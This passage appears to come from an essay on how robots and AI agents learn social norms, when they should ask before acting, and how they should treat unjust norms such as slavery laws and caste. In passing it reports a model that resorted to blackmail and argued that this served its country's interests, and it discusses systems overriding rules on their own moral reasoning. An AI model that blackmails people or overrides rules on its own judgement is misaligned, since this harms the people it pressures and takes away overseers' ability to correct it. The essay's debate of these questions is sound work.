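A well-meaning system can still do harm while it is learning. If a robot learns mainly from its own violations, as the models in NormGym did, other people bear the consequences of its mistakes. That is acceptable when the robot gets the armchair wrong three mornings in a row and people frown at it each time. But it can't safely learn by trial and error not to tell visitors about a resident's diagnosis, because even one disclosure can't be undone.

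Asking first avoids the harm but takes up people's time. Let p be the probability that an action breaks a norm, H the harm if it does, and c the bother of asking. A robot that gives equal weight to expected harm and bother should ask whenever pH is greater than c. As an invented example, suppose c is 1, there is a 10% chance that the armchair is reserved, and the harm of using it if it is reserved is 5. Then pH is 0.5, and the robot can use the armchair without asking. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a resident mustn't eat what is on the tray, but the harm would be 10,000, pH is 10 and the robot should ask.

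To use this rule, the robot must have some idea of how bad a violation would be before it knows whether the norm exists. Sanctions are a poor guide, because people may glare harder at someone who sits in the wrong chair than at someone who leaves the garden gate unlatched, even though a confused resident could wander out. Language models can help because people have written a great deal about poisons, falls and broken confidences. The most serious norms are often the best documented, so a robot that uses a language model can know most of them on its first day and learn minor ones, such as who sits where, by trial and error. It could still make a serious mistake when the stakes are high and the facts are local, such as one resident's allergy, so staff should tell it those facts outright.

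The number of machines also matters. If a company places the same robot in 1,000 homes and each robot has to break a rule once to learn it, the robots will commit 1,000 violations. They could share what they learn about hazards that exist everywhere, but sharing local customs would help them little and might expose residents' private affairs.

### Norms that a system should not follow

The norms discussed so far have been worth following, but slavery and caste were also systems of norms, and people enforced them vigorously. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required ordinary Americans to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and anyone who helped them escape faced a fine of up to $1,000 and six months in prison. An agent with excellent normative competence would have detected these sanctions, attributed them correctly, and learned to hand people over. The theory of appropriateness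 would not have corrected this behavior, because it describes the norms a society upholds but gives no basis for judging them.

Designers could respond with universal constraints, a short list of things that a system must never do in any community, such as help hold a person captive. A fixed list is easy to test, and nobody can argue the system out of it. But people write such lists with the blind spots of their own time. The United States Constitution protected some rights and also required the return of people who escaped from slavery. A short list also can't name every small humiliation. Some Indian tea stalls have kept separate cups for Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable. A ban on "unfair treatment" would cover the cups, but the system would then have to judge what is unfair instead of following a simple rule.

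Hadfield and her co-authors rely on institutions to correct bad norms. This leaves the decision with people and has sometimes worked. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, but in a large national survey in 2011–12, about a quarter of households said they still practised it. An agent that followed the courts would treat the practice as forbidden, while one that followed neighbours' sanctions would help keep it going. Institutions can also exclude the people who most need them. In the American South before the Civil War, black people generally could not testify in court against white people.

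Machines that enforce norms could make unjust ones harder to change. Two disapproving looks were too few to keep the tired visitor out of the armchair, but five were enough. Similarly, a resident who would have lunch with the unpopular man despite two people's glares might stay away if three robots had learned to show disapproval too. Unjust norms often weaken because some people stop bothering to enforce them, and they could not weaken this way if machines never stopped. This is a strong reason not to let AI agents punish violations merely because the people around them do.

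Finally, a system might be able to criticise a norm by moral reasoning. It could check who is harmed, whether those people accept the rule, and whether the reasons for it would still hold if the people involved changed places. This could catch wrongs that no list mentions and no court has considered. Jagadeesh and colleagues included universal fairness among the traits they trained, so developers can apparently encourage something like this. However, the researchers say that society as a whole should decide which values AI systems ought to have.

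Moral reasoning can also go wrong. The model that turned to blackmail produced an argument that this served its country's interests. Ward points out that a system able to reflect on its own values may change them, which would make it harder to align. When a system deliberately breaks a rule, people can't easily tell whether its reasoning correctly identified an injustice or led it to do something terrible.

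One compromise is to let a model criticise a norm but not override it. Kutasov and colleagues got their best examples of reasoning about similar cases from an instruction in which a model that finds a rule unjust argues loudly for changing it but leaves the final decision to people. Developers could also let the model refuse to take part in what it objects to. In the dining room, the robot would sit with the man, tell the manager why, and refuse to glare at anyone who joined them.

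This compromise would have had serious consequences in 1850. A robot in Boston could have refused to help the slave catchers and told them what it thought of the law. But if it was also committed to honesty and to working within the rules, it would not have lied about who was hiding in the attic, and many people would say it should have. The argument for accepting this harm is that nobody can yet reliably distinguish a machine with sound moral judgement from one with a persuasive bad argument. This argument weakens as researchers get better at telling them apart.
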